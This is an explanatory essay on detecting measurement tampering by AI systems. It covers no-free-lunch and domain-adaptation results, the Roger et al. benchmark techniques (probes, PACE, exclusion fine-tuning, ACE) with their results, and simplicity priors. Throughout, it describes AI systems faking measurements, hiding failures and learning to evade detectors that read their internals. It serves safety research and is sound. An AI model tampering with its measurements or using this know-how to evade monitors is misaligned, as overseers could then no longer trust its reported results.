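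The no-free-lunch theorems state this in terms of averages. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. After tasting six kinds, a learner has to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. Whatever it predicts, it gets both right in one of the four possible outcomes, one right in two of them, and neither right in the last. If all four outcomes are equally likely, its expected error is one half, regardless of how it learned from the first six.

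The theorem applies even to methods that nobody would recommend. Cross-validation chooses between learning methods by testing each on data held back from training and keeping the best. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) considers "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst. Loosely speaking, anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation outside the training set on as many possible patterns as it does worse.

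Critics have objected to the assumption that all patterns are equally likely. Under this assumption, training labels are no evidence about other cases. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. If every sequence of colours is equally likely, tomorrow's sky is as likely to be green as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and say the assumption amounts to explicitly assuming that learning is impossible.

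Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answers that he uses the uniform distribution to show that a method's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets, and that he never meant it to describe the world. He adds that knowing real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to choose a method.

That last remark applies to tampering detectors. The world has structure, but the outcome tracker and the belief tracker both exploit it, so its existence doesn't favour either. The objection to uniform averages doesn't affect the argument about detectors, which uses only two labellings, both plausible, and doesn't average over all possible ones.

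Ordinary machine learning mostly avoids these difficulties because new cases come from the same source as the training cases. Hard cases come from a different source, so good results on held-out trusted cases guarantee nothing about them. In *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert proves that reasoning alone cannot connect a good fit on the training set with accuracy outside it. Anyone who relies on that connection, for instance by training a network with back-propagation, implicitly assumes something about the physical world.

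Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning algorithms can be justified despite the "no free lunch" results. They accept that a procedure which takes only data as input must have a bias built in, but many standard algorithms also take a *model*, a class of candidate rules that the user supplies. Learning theory can justify such an algorithm by showing that it does about as well as possible relative to that class. For detectors, the assumption therefore belongs in the choice of candidates. If a developer could supply a class that contained the outcome tracker and no belief trackers, fitting the trusted labels would be a sound way to find the outcome tracker.

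### Domain adaptation

The closest mathematical relative of the tampering problem is domain adaptation, in which a learner gets labelled cases from a source and unlabelled cases from a different target, and has to do well on the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three assumptions that people make in order to justify this:

- **Covariate shift:** any given case has the same label, or the same probabilities of each label, in the source and the target.
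- **Similar inputs:** the source and the target contain similar cases, ignoring labels.
- **A good joint rule:** some rule in the learner's class has a low error rate on both.

They prove that covariate shift combined with either one of the other assumptions is not enough. For any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling of the cases satisfies both assumptions and, with probability at least one half, gives the learner an error rate of at least one half on the target. Their proof uses two labellings that agree on the source and are opposite on the target. The learner cannot tell which is correct, and its two error rates on the target sum to 1, so they pick the labelling on which it does worse. This is the derivation given above for detectors.

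The diamond programs meet every assumption except similarity. They satisfy covariate shift because a program has the same outcome whichever set it belongs to. They also have a good joint rule, the outcome tracker, which makes no errors on either set if the predictor understands the programs.

Ben-David and colleagues measure similarity by how often two rules in the class disagree in the source and in the target. They take the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of rules and double it. Suppose the class contains only the outcome tracker and the measurement tracker. Among programs with good readings, these never disagree on the trusted set but disagree on a fifth of the untrusted set, so the distance is 0.4. An earlier theorem that the paper cites then allows a rule with no errors on trusted positives to have an error rate of up to 0.4 on untrusted positives. The measurement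 tracker's error rate on untrusted positives is 0.2.

When the inputs are similar and a good joint rule exists, adaptation succeeds even with the simplest learning method. Developers cannot use this result directly, because the trusted set excludes the cases where the trackers disagree.

One popular remedy is to give more weight to the labelled cases that most resemble the target. Ben-David and colleagues construct two tasks with the same source data and target inputs but different target labels. Reweighting reduces the error from nearly 1 to nearly 0 in the first task and raises it from nearly 0 to nearly 1 in the second. It would not favour either of the two trackers. Even if developers put all the weight on the most complicated trusted programs, both trackers would still fit all of them.

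Developers have plenty of unlabelled hard cases, but the impossibility proofs hold even when the learner has any number of them. They don't help because the inputs look the same under both labellings. By Bayes' rule, if the programs are equally likely to turn up under O and B, seeing them leaves the odds at 3 to 1. Learning from these cases requires an assumption that connects the inputs to the labels, for example that fake positives form a separate cluster.

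Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, show that under the right assumptions unlabelled data provably helps and can make up most of the required sample. They also show that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the total data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible cases grows.

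### Better labels and the regress

Labelling the hard cases would be the most direct way to defeat the argument. Better-informed labels rule out a detector that tracks the original labeller's beliefs, but not one that also uses what people have since learned. As the transistor example showed, such a detector fits the new labels too and fails where the better-informed labeller would.

Let *W*₀ be the set of cases that fool the first labeller, *W*₁ the set that fools the better-informed one, and so on. If each labeller understands everything the previous one did, each set is contained in the one before. For each labeller there is a belief tracker, and the argument applies to it as long as some case fools that labeller, so the regress ends only with a labeller whom no case can fool.

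Better labels still help. Each improvement leaves a planner with fewer ways to get a good verdict dishonestly, and at some point it may be unable to find any that remain. A developer who stops improving the labels there is assuming that the planner cannot find them. This may be a reasonable assumption, particularly for a weak planner, but the labels do not establish it.

Time and better instruments can also reveal a hidden fact. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. Friedl and colleagues represent the telescope as an additional arrow into Galle's decision. Similarly, a stolen diamond might turn up at an auction a year later and give the developers a reliable label for a hard case. Thefts that nobody discovers would be labelled "safe" or not labelled, so a detector could fit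 all the late labels by tracking what people will eventually believe.

### Objections to the other premises

Real labellers make mistakes, so premise 2, that beliefs match outcomes in every trusted case, is never quite true. These mistakes usually make the problem worse. If a trick in one trusted case predictably fools the labeller, and the wrong label has a probability of 0.01 under O and 0.99 under B, the learner's odds in favour of O fall from 3 to 1 to 1 to 33. A random slip would have left the odds unchanged. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, because the problem remains even without them.

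Premise 2 can also fail in a helpful way, if some labels are correct where the person's belief is wrong. Those labels have to come from someone who knows more, such as the operator who stages the tampering, and relying on that person adds another step to the regress.

On premise 3, people might almost never be wrong about the plans a real system produces. If they were never wrong, the belief tracker would be harmless and nobody would need a special detector. But mistakes that are rare among all plans can be common among the plans a search selects. Suppose a planner considers 10,000 plans, of which 40 protect the diamond and 10 only appear to. Only one plan in a thousand is deceptive, but a planner that picks at random from the 50 plans a belief tracker accepts will choose a deceptive one a fifth of the time. Theorem 5.2 does not address how often such errors occur. It requires only that the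 evaluator err on some distribution outside training, however remote.

Premise 4, that the model can express both trackers, may fail for either one. If the predictor does not represent the outcome in any usable form, the outcome tracker isn't available, and no training method will find it. The developers would much prefer the belief tracker to be unavailable. Restricting the detector to a small probe, for example, would prevent it from carrying out a person's whole chain of reasoning about a video. But the probe might not need to do that reasoning if the predictor already models what people will believe, because it could read that belief off the predictor's activations as easily as anything else. Restricting the detector therefore helps only if the restriction happens to exclude what people believe and keep what is true, which depends on how the predictor represents the two.

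Premise 5 is false of any actual training run. Taken literally, it would prevent training from finishing, because to return one of two detectors that fit equally well, an algorithm must break the tie somehow, if only through its random starting weights. The realistic version of the premise is that developers do not know how their method breaks such ties. This is close to what Friedl and colleagues mean by "indifferent". It describes the developers' knowledge, which research can change.

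### Why possible failure need not be probable

The premises imply that training may return a belief tracker, but not how likely this is. Treating two rules as equally likely because they fit the training data equally well assumes a particular prior. Applied to every possible rule, the same reasoning would give us no grounds to expect a blue sky tomorrow rather than a green one.

A pessimist who predicts that training will produce a belief tracker relies on a claim about inductive bias as much as an optimist does. There are many belief trackers, one for each possible labeller, and perhaps only one outcome tracker, but their number alone doesn't make a belief tracker the more likely result. There are also countless rules like the one that outputs "banana" in 2022, and nobody expects training to produce one.

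Christiano and colleagues at first found it plausible that training on easy cases would work, since the predictor already has an understanding of the situation and translating it may be the most natural way to answer. They rejected the method because they could also tell a plausible story in which it fails, and by their standard a possible failure is reason enough to keep looking. A developer deciding whether to rely on a detector needs to know how likely the failure is, which depends on how tampering works and on which rules the network learns most readily.

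## The assumption that tampering leaves traces in redundant measurements

A detector could tell fake positives from real ones if the way tampering works gives the fake ones some feature that real ones lack. Roger and colleagues propose two such features, both of which depend on having several measurements of the same outcome.

The *traces assumption* is that failed tampering tends to leave evidence. If the SmartVault hacks only one of two cameras, the two pictures will conflict, and if it hacks both badly, the footage may look fake. If a plan that involves no tampering fails, every reading shows that the diamond is gone. Conflicting readings would therefore reveal attempted tampering, even when nobody can understand the plan that produced them.

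The *different-cause assumption* is that measurements agree for a different reason when they are faked. In an ordinary vault, shine, hardness and description all look good because the same diamond produces all three, whereas in the program that overwrites the vault's methods, someone arranged each one separately. The measurements in a hard real positive may agree for the same reason as in trusted cases, unlike those in a fake positive.

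These are claims about the vault, but a detector takes its input from the predictor, so the predictor has to share the structure, for example by computing once whether the diamond is there and using the result for all three readings. Roger and colleagues call their optimism quite speculative and are not sure that the idea behind the traces assumption is fully coherent.

A single yes-or-no measurement supports neither assumption. A failed attempt to tamper with it gives the same bad reading as an honest failure, and there is no other reading to check it against. One camera can be enough, however, because a video contains many bits of information that have to be consistent with each other.

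Taking several measurements does not guarantee traces either. Suppose the diamond is gone and a plan fakes each of three readings with a 90% chance of success, independently of the others. All three look good 73% of the time, they conflict 27% of the time, and they all look bad 0.1% of the time. If one trick instead controls all three readings and works 90% of the time, the readings never conflict. When the trick fails, all three look bad, as they would after an ordinary theft. The assumption that tampering leaves traces therefore holds only if tampering has parts that can fail separately.

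### Conflicting readings as partial labels

If the traces assumption holds, developers know that a hard case with conflicting readings involved tampering, even though they have no outcome labels for hard cases. The diamond training data contains 3,000 programs with conflicting readings.

None of the 3,000 cases of partial tampering is a fake positive, because in a fake positive every reading looks good. A detector trained on them must therefore generalise from partial to complete tampering, and the labels do not determine how it will do so. The argument from equal fit still applies, but the step is smaller than generalising from cases with no tampering.

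### What each technique trains

All of the techniques fit a score *s*(*x*) between 0 and 1 to a target *t*, which is 0 or 1, by minimising the average cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[ *t* · log *s*(*x*) + (1 − *t*) · log(1 − *s*(*x*)) ]

They differ in which cases they use and what target each case gets. T is the trusted set and U is the untrusted set. A plus sign marks cases in which all measurements look good, a minus sign marks cases with at least one bad measurement, and Uⁱ is the set of untrusted cases whose measurements conflict.

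| Technique | What training adjusts | Target 1 | Target 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on trusted data | Whole model | T⁺ | T⁻ |
| Probe on trusted data | Probe only | T⁺ | T⁻ |
| Fine-tuning on all data | Whole model | T⁺, U⁺ | T⁻, U⁻ |
| Probing for evidence of tampering | Probe only | T | Uⁱ |
| Dirtiness probing | Probe only | T⁺ | U⁺ |
| Probing after concept erasure | Probe only, on altered activations | T⁺ | T⁻ |
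| Exclusion fine-tuning | Whole model | T⁺ | T⁻, U⁻ |

No technique assigns different targets to untrusted real positives and untrusted fake positives, so any detector that separates them must rely on an assumption about the data or the model.

Fine-tuning on trusted data works if the hard cases are not too different from the easy ones and the outcome is easier to compute than whether all measurements look good. The model may then learn the outcome because it is the simpler rule. Training only a probe on the frozen predictor requires that the predictor's activations contain the outcome and that the probe finds it instead of the measurements. The second requirement is demanding, because the predictor's training guarantees that the activations also contain the measurements.

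Fine-tuning on all data produces the predictor itself and also trains the model to predict each measurement separately. The predictor can help as a detector only if it is more confident about good readings when there is no tampering. A perfect predictor would be equally confident about good readings with and without tampering, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

### Probing for evidence of tampering

This technique directly applies the assumption that tampering leaves traces. The probe learns to distinguish trusted cases, which contain no tampering, from untrusted cases with conflicting readings. The developers hope it will then give fake positives low scores, because fake positives also involve tampering.

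At least three rules fit this training data perfectly:

- The score is high if there was no tampering.
- The score is high if the measurements will agree.
- The score is high if the case is easy.

The last rule fits because every case with target 1 is trusted and no case with target 0 is. Only the rule about tampering separates real positives from fake ones. The measurements agree in all untrusted positives, so the rule about agreement gives them all the same score, and there is no reason to expect the rule about easiness to rank the real ones higher.

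The probe will favour the right rule only if the predictor represents complete tampering much as it represents partial tampering, and if the probe finds this similarity more readily than the alternatives. Roger and colleagues tried to change which rule the probe favours by adding other untrusted cases with target 1. Adding those with uniformly bad readings gave the probe examples of hard cases without conflicts. This worked about as well as the original version on the diamond programs but not on another dataset. Adding the untrusted positives failed, which is unsurprising because it labels fake positives as free of tampering.

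Roger and colleagues also built a dataset on which the probe learns the wrong rule. Its stories describe an AI system that may deceive an auditor, and each story states whether the auditor's checks will conflict and whether the auditor will find evidence of tampering. Probing for evidence of tampering performed poorly on this dataset because the probe could learn whether the auditor would find evidence instead of whether tampering had occurred. Training a whole model from scratch on the same targets worked much better, with some versions reaching an AUROC of 0.9 to 0.95. Roger and colleagues think that learning to predict measurements had made the evidence too prominent in the predictor.

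That dataset is unrealistic because plans do not normally include a statement of whether they will be caught. But a capable predictor might infer what an overseer would notice, and the probe could then learn the same wrong rule.

### Dirtiness probing and concept erasure

Dirtiness probing does not use conflicting measurements and assumes only that fake positives are stranger than real ones. The probe learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives. A perfect probe would be useless because it would put all untrusted positives, real and fake, in the same class. The technique therefore depends on the probe being imperfect and more confident that the fakes are untrusted. Probing the activations from which the model predicts the overall result may help, because anything strange in them is more likely to concern the measurements than something like the length of the program.

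Probing after concept erasure, or PACE, tries to stop a probe from relying on the measurements. Roger and colleagues first find the average difference between the activations *z* of untrusted positives and those of other untrusted cases:

*d* = mean of *z* over U⁺ − mean of *z* over U⁻

They scale this to a vector *n* of length 1 and remove that direction from every activation:

π(*z*) = *z* − ⟨*z*, *n*⟩ *n*

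Here ⟨*z*, *n*⟩ is the inner product, which measures how far *z* extends in the direction of *n*. A probe trained on the trusted labels can then use only what is left.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, a large one that depends on the measurements and a small one that depends on whether the diamond is there. Real positives are at (3, 1), fake positives at (3, −1), and negatives, which have no diamond and bad readings, at (−3, −1). The trusted cases used to train a probe include only real positives and negatives. If the probe points in the direction (3, 1), real positives score 10, negatives −10 and fake positives 8. Fake positives still rank below real ones, but a little noise in the first number would make some of them score higher than some real positives.

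If a fifth of the untrusted positives are fake, as in the diamond data, *d* is (6, 1.6). The projection then reduces each activation to one number, which is 0.19 for real positives, −0.19 for negatives and −1.74 for fake positives. The probe learns from the trusted cases to give higher numbers higher scores, so fakes now get by far the lowest scores.

With fewer fakes, the two numbers are more strongly correlated, so erasing the measurements also erases most of the information about the diamond. If only one untrusted positive in a hundred is fake, the trusted cases are at about 0.01 and −0.01, and noise will easily hide the difference. PACE therefore assumes that the predictor represents the outcome separately from the measurements and that fakes are common enough to distinguish the two. In line with this, Roger and colleagues found that PACE overtook the other probes on the diamond programs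 when fakes were numerous relative to real positives.

### Exclusion fine-tuning

Exclusion fine-tuning applies the different-cause assumption. It still trains the model to predict each measurement on all cases, but it leaves out untrusted positives when training the overall output, which predicts whether all measurements look good.

Suppose the predictor computes one feature for the diamond and a separate tampering feature for each measurement. It predicts a good reading if either the diamond feature or that measurement's tampering feature is on. In trusted positives, the diamond feature is enough to explain the overall result. In the remaining untrusted cases, at least one reading is bad, so the overall target is 0. This training does not require the overall output to use the tampering features, and the hope is that the connections from those features to the overall output will decay.

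But the connections need not disappear either. If the predictor works out each reading first and then checks whether all of them are good, this procedure fits every remaining case, so training creates no pressure to change it. The technique assumes that the overall output draws directly on the diamond feature.

Its own results cast doubt on this explanation. On the diamond programs it had an AUROC of 0.89, but training only the overall output on the same restricted cases gave 0.90. Continuing to train the separate measurements was supposed to preserve the tampering features for their proper use, but it did not visibly improve the AUROC.

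### The four datasets

Roger and colleagues compared the techniques on the diamond programs and three other datasets. In the *generated stories*, an AI system has to earn a certain profit and describes its plan. GPT-4 predicts what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, calling the bank and examining transactions. These predictions are the measurements, and the outcome is GPT-4's judgement of whether the money is really in the account. Trusted stories use very simple language. Some untrusted stories include honest plans that sound like tampering because they involve hacking or forgery. In others, hackers try to make a successful AI system look like a failure.

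The *text properties* dataset is more contrived. Each case contains a text and a list of rules for modifying it, such as "if the text contains more than ten full stops, add expressions of joy, confident predictions and a reference to a film". The outcome is whether the text meets the condition in the last rule. The measurements check whether the modified text has the three properties that this rule would add. Other rules can produce a fake positive by adding similar properties.

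In the *function correctness* dataset, the outcome is whether a Python function does what its description requires, and the measurements are its test results. A function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first is wrong, but passes tests on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The trusted functions have at most four lines, and Roger and colleagues removed any that passed some tests despite being wrong.

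| Dataset | Predictor | Training cases | Fake positives in training | AUROC for predicting measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 25,000 in each of 8 variants | 8% | 0.93–0.97 |
| Generated stories | Pythia, 1.4 billion | 3,825 | 13% | 0.91–0.92 |
| Text properties | MPT, 7 billion | 5,313 | 2% | 0.75–0.84 |
| Function correctness | CodeGen, 2 billion | 113,560 | 4.5% | 0.77–0.80 |

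The fake-positive shares are fractions of all training cases, including the trusted ones. The last column gives the range between predicting single measurements and predicting whether all of them look good. The tests used separate validation sets, in which fakes made up 40% of the diamond and function cases, 21% of the text cases and 13% of the stories.

The comparison model trained on the true outcomes is also a probe. Its AUROC is a supervised ceiling, showing how much information about the outcome a probe can extract from the predictor. The researchers also fine-tuned the whole model on true outcomes, but this gives a looser ceiling because the model may learn things the predictor never represented.

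### Results in 2023

| Dataset | Techniques that beat the simple baselines | Distance from the supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | All four specialised techniques | At most 0.07 for the best |
| Generated stories | Probing for evidence of tampering, dirtiness probing, PACE | Clear gap below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | Probing for evidence of tampering, dirtiness probing | Clear gap |
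| Function correctness | None | Large gap |

Probing for evidence of tampering did best on the diamond programs, with an AUROC of 0.93, followed by dirtiness probing with 0.91. Even the latest version of the paper is inconsistent about how good this is. According to the results section, no technique came close to the ceiling, but according to the summary table and the discussion, several almost matched it. Since no AUROC exceeds 1, the best technique was at most 0.07 below the ceiling. Whether that is close depends on how the detector is used. At 0.93, it ranks a fake above a real positive in 7% of random pairs, and a planner that searches for fakes with high scores will find the ones the detector misranks.

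A working detector also needs a cut-off score. Roger and colleagues set one without true labels by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the scores of all positives and treating the lower curve as the fakes. They aimed to let through 5% of fakes, and let through 3.8% with the tampering probe and 3.5% with the dirtiness probe. They warn that real data may form more than two clusters.

The diamond detectors did about as well on kinds of tampering left out of training as on those included, which is encouraging because developers will not know every trick in advance. The detectors also did almost as well after the researchers replaced Python keywords and common words with arbitrary letters. Roger and colleagues take this as a hint that the models mostly use patterns in the data rather than what they had learned earlier about Python. If so, a detector could succeed because the programs came from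 a limited set of templates.

On the generated stories, some probes fit the trusted data but did worse than guessing on the hard cases. Their AUROCs were well below 0.5, so they tended to score fakes above real positives. Some feature that distinguished good trusted stories from bad ones had the opposite relationship in the hard stories. In an easier version of the stories, where honest plans rarely sounded like tampering, both the tampering probe and the dirtiness probe solved the task as far as the researchers could measure.

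On function correctness, the simple baselines beat every specialised technique, which surprised the researchers. They mainly blame the difficulty of the task, since the model was poor at predicting both test results and correctness. The dataset also violates the traces assumption. A function with an ordinary bug often passes some tests and fails others, so conflicting results are not evidence of tampering. A predictor may not even need to know whether a function is correct, because it can look for errors only in the lines each test runs. In the text properties dataset, conflicts can also arise by chance.

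The failures may therefore reflect these two datasets as much as the techniques. But function correctness is the closest of the four to a problem that developers already face, and ordinary buggy code produces conflicting test results. To use the traces assumption there, developers would need measurements that all change together when there is an honest mistake.

The successes are also limited because the benchmark only shows whether a detector does better than a measurement tracker. A belief tracker based on a patient programmer would also get an AUROC near 1 on the diamond programs.

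### A follow-up in 2025

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, used the diamond programs and the generated stories again, with models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters. Probing for evidence of tampering was again the best technique, with AUROCs of 0.985 and 0.961, compared with the 0.95 and 0.86 they give for 2023. They suspect that small differences in how they trained the predictor explain the improvement, and they caution against comparing the two sets of results directly.

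Their own method, ACE, does not use the untrusted measurements. It trains two classifiers that must both fit the trusted labels. It then finds the untrusted cases on which the classifiers already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently there. For tampering, it encourages disagreement in only one direction, where the first classifier accepts the case and the second rejects it. The second classifier serves as the detector, because people expect tampering to hide bad outcomes rather than good ones.

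On the diamond programs, ACE came within 0.01 of the tampering probe. On the stories, it clearly beat the simple baselines but not the probe. These results matter if a system tampers so well that its failures leave no traces, because ACE doesn't need conflicting readings.

It needs other assumptions instead. The developer has to set a minimum rate at which the two classifiers should disagree. Daniels and colleagues set it to 10%, roughly the rate of fake positives in the data. In their experiments on other tasks, a minimum of 50% gave poor results when the true rate was lower. They propose a way to estimate the rate without labels, but describe its threshold as somewhat ad hoc. They also acknowledge that the classifiers may come to disagree about some unrelated feature. Even a sensible disagreement could be between a measurement tracker and a belief tracker.

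### The comparison with weak-to-strong generalisation

Weak-to-strong generalisation is the problem of getting good results from a strong model when only a weaker supervisor can label its training data. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied it in 2023 by fine-tuning large language models on labels from smaller ones. Tampering detection is a special case, and *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that it is easier than the general problem.

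A weak supervisor can make any sort of mistake, including honest ones. In tampering detection, by contrast, developers assume that the measurements are good enough to reveal the outcome unless something interferes with them. They then need to detect only one kind of error, and the two structural assumptions give them something specific to look for in the predictor.

Methods for the general problem rely on broader properties. Burns and colleagues sometimes improved accuracy by rewarding the strong model for being confident as well as for matching its supervisor. This might help if the model represents the truth more prominently than the supervisor's opinion. The post argues that a model trained on human writing, or on measurements that are often faked, may instead represent what people think more prominently than what is true. According to the post, there is no particular known reason for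 the structure of tampering to disappear in such models. Another argument it gives against the general approach is that Burns and colleagues found no technique that reliably improved results.

This comparison is a reasonable argument for working on tampering first, but the evidence is weaker than the comparison suggests. The tampering techniques didn't reliably improve results either, since they failed on one dataset in four. The dataset in which each story's text stated the evidence also showed that a prominent feature related to the measurements can mislead the tampering probe too.

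The argument also depends on the measurements being sufficient when nobody tampers with them. Developers can measure how much electricity a power station generates, but they may have no comparable measurements for a research idea whose value will be clear only once the whole project succeeds. Roger and colleagues accept that even perfect tampering detection would not catch a system that quietly produced poor research of this kind.

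### Tampering without traces

Some tampering may leave no evidence, even when it fails. Like the single trick in the earlier example, taking control of the computer that collects all the readings could involve no separate parts that might go wrong. Independent sensors make such tampering harder but may not prevent it.

Training could also remove the traces. A system rewarded for good readings gains nothing from conflicting ones, so it will learn either to do the task or to tamper more reliably. In the earlier example, raising the chance of faking each reading from 90% to 99% reduces the share of attempts with conflicting readings from 27% to 3%. The probe would then have few conflicting readings to learn from by the time complete tampering had become common.

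Roger and colleagues suggest two ways to replace the missing examples. People could write cases of partial tampering, which should be possible even if they cannot fake every measurement at once. Developers could also train a copy of the system with a smaller penalty for conflicting readings and let it act in an environment where tampering does little harm. Either way, developers would have to assume that the tampering in these examples resembles what the original system does.

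### Tampering by third parties

A probe for tampering does not track whether the diamond is safe, which matters when someone other than the AI system interferes. Suppose a robber tries to rig the cameras. If the SmartVault protects them, the diamond is safe, but a slightly different course of events would have left conflicting pictures. Conflicting pictures were just as likely in the case where the robber succeeds. Roger and colleagues recognise that the traces assumption does not distinguish these cases.

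Their diamond benchmark mostly avoids this difficulty because the validation set leaves out programs in which the diamond is still there but at least one reading would have looked good without it. These programs make up half of the generated data and remain in the training set. The researchers justify leaving them out of the test by arguing that a developer can penalise unnecessary tampering along with theft, since either policy removes the incentive to tamper. This is sensible if only the AI system tampers. If others do too, the developer would be penalising the system for defending the diamond against them.

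### The missing definition

Nobody has stated the two assumptions precisely enough to check them on a new task. The post on weak-to-strong generalisation calls them "somewhat fuzzy" and acknowledges that it lacks a definition that would settle whether a dataset has the right structure. It judges that, of the four datasets, the diamond programs and the stories had both properties to a reasonable extent, the text dataset probably had only the different-cause property, and function correctness might have neither.

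Without a definition, developers cannot infer from a technique's success on the diamond programs that it will work on their own system. The different-cause assumption is particularly vague because it requires a way to tell when two predictions have the same reason, which would mean explaining the predictor's behaviour mechanistically.

### Pressure to evade the detector

The 2023 tests used fixed datasets, so nothing in them was trying to avoid detection. Roger and colleagues list this as a limitation and recommend experiments that use reinforcement learning to reward a system for evading the detector. Such experiments would also show whether the system understands its own tampering, which handwritten examples cannot show.

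A commenter on the weak-to-strong post objected that penalising detected tampering trains a system to avoid both tampering and detection, and that a smart enough system will eventually settle on avoiding detection. Another argued that manipulation is often hard to separate from desirable behaviour. A system that gets good ratings by pleasing its users may have no clear boundary between serving them and manipulating them, and training against obvious manipulation could leave subtle manipulation in place.

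The reply in the same discussion was that the detector reads the model's internals rather than relying on a human list of bad behaviour. If the model represents tampering as a distinct reason for getting a high rating, a fixed technique might keep recognising it as the model becomes more capable. This would answer the second objection in cases where the model represents the distinction clearly even though people can't see it.

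Roger and colleagues suggest training the system that chooses actions to predict measurements as well, so that it also serves as the predictor. Any penalty based on the detector would then also affect the representations that the detector reads. The system could avoid the penalty by no longer tampering, or by representing tampering in a way the detector no longer recognises. The trusted labels would fit both cases equally well.

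## The assumption that the outcome tracker is the simpler rule

If the labels fit the outcome tracker and the belief tracker equally well, even a mild preference for simple rules could decide which one training produces, so someone has to establish which is simpler. The outcome tracker may seem simpler because it only has to specify where the predictor stores each fact a person asks about, whereas the belief tracker has to specify the person's whole picture of the world and a way of reasoning with it. Christiano and colleagues describe this intuition and explain why they don't rely on it.

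### Length and time

One measure of simplicity is description length. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(*f*) of a rule *f* is the length in bits of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that computes it. The conditional version K(*f* | *p*) is the length of the shortest program that computes *f* when given *p* as an extra input. No general method can compute either quantity, so experiments use stand-ins such as the size of a compressed file.

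The other measure is computation time, which can conflict with length. A program that tries every possible password is short but very slow, while a table of stored answers is long but quick to consult.

The conditional version matters for detectors because the predictor already exists and the detector can read whatever the predictor has computed. Suppose the predictor has a million variables, one of which records whether the diamond is in the vault. An instruction to read that variable takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is about a million. With a billion variables, it would take about 30 bits.

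If the predictor models the people in its world, one of its variables might record what a viewer would conclude, and reading that variable would also take the belief tracker about 20 bits. The measurement tracker needs even fewer bits, because the predicted readings are the predictor's output and the tracker only has to check that they are all good.

| What the predictor computes in a familiar form | Outcome tracker | Belief tracker | Measurement tracker |
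|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond's location only | Short | Long | Very short |
| The diamond's location and people's beliefs | Short | Short | Very short |
| People's beliefs only | Long | Short | Very short |
| Neither | Long, with no fixed limit | Long, but fixed | Very short |

The outcome tracker has a clear advantage over the belief tracker only in the first row, and it has no clear advantage over the measurement tracker in any row. A preference for short rules is therefore harmful unless the trusted set includes cases that the measurement tracker gets wrong, such as clumsy tampering, and the trusted diamond programs include no such cases.

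### What thirty bits are worth

A description-length prior gives a rule of K bits a starting probability proportional to 2^(−K). If K_O and K_B are the lengths of the two trackers, given the predictor, then:

P(O) / P(B) = 2^(K_B − K_O)

If the outcome tracker takes 200 bits to describe and the belief tracker takes 230, the difference is less than four characters of ordinary text, but the odds in favour of the outcome tracker are 2³⁰ to 1, or about a billion to one.

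Switching to another programming language may reverse an advantage this small. The switch changes the length of every rule by up to some constant, which is negligible for very long programs but can easily exceed 30 bits. In a neural network, which has no official language, the architecture, starting weights and training procedure together determine which rules are in effect short.

The odds can also reverse as the predictor becomes harder to translate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the outcome tracker takes 100 bits plus 20 for each layer of abstraction between the predictor's concepts and the person's, while the belief tracker always takes 230. With five layers, the outcome tracker takes 200 bits and is favoured by a billion to one. With eight layers, it takes 260 bits, and the belief tracker is favoured by the same odds.

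Christiano and colleagues illustrate such layers with a predictor whose model of physics goes from rigid bodies down to molecules, atoms and fields, while the person still wants to know how many people are in the room. They concede that this example isn't very realistic and that the layers could not continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. But they expect other mismatches to have the same effect, and find it plausible that translation is already complex for existing deep learning models.

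In their Game of Life example, the outcome tracker has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The belief tracker has to store rules for how the inhabitants expect objects to behave, and these grow more slowly, so it is shorter if the objects are large enough. It may also be faster, because the outcome tracker has to check every cell in a pattern while the inhabitants observe only coarse block counts.

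A *speed prior* also takes running time into account. One standard version gives a rule a weight of 2^(−K) / T, where T is its running time, so doubling T reduces the weight as much as adding one bit to K. Suppose that reasoning like a person takes 10⁸ steps. An outcome tracker that reads ten variables in ten steps is ten million times faster, which raises its weight as much as removing about 23 bits from K. One that combines ten billion variables from an enormous predictor is a hundred times slower than reasoning like a person, which lowers its weight as much as adding about 7 bits.

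### Mistakes in the labels

Learnable labelling errors can easily outweigh advantages of this size. One can compare rules that don't fit perfectly by adding each rule's length to the number of bits needed to record the labels given its predictions. A label to which the rule gave probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use this total in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* to show that trained networks compress real labels.

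Suppose that 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong because the labeller keeps falling for a trick. The belief tracker predicts every label, including the wrong ones, so recording them costs it nothing. The outcome tracker does best by giving its own answer a probability of 0.99 each time, which costs:

9,900 × −log₂(0.99) + 100 × −log₂(0.01) ≈ 144 + 664 = 808 bits

A 30-bit advantage makes no difference against that. Even five such mistakes would cancel it if both trackers allowed a 1% chance of error on every label, because each mistake would then add about 6.6 more bits to the outcome tracker's total than to the belief tracker's. Random slips would add the same number of bits to both.

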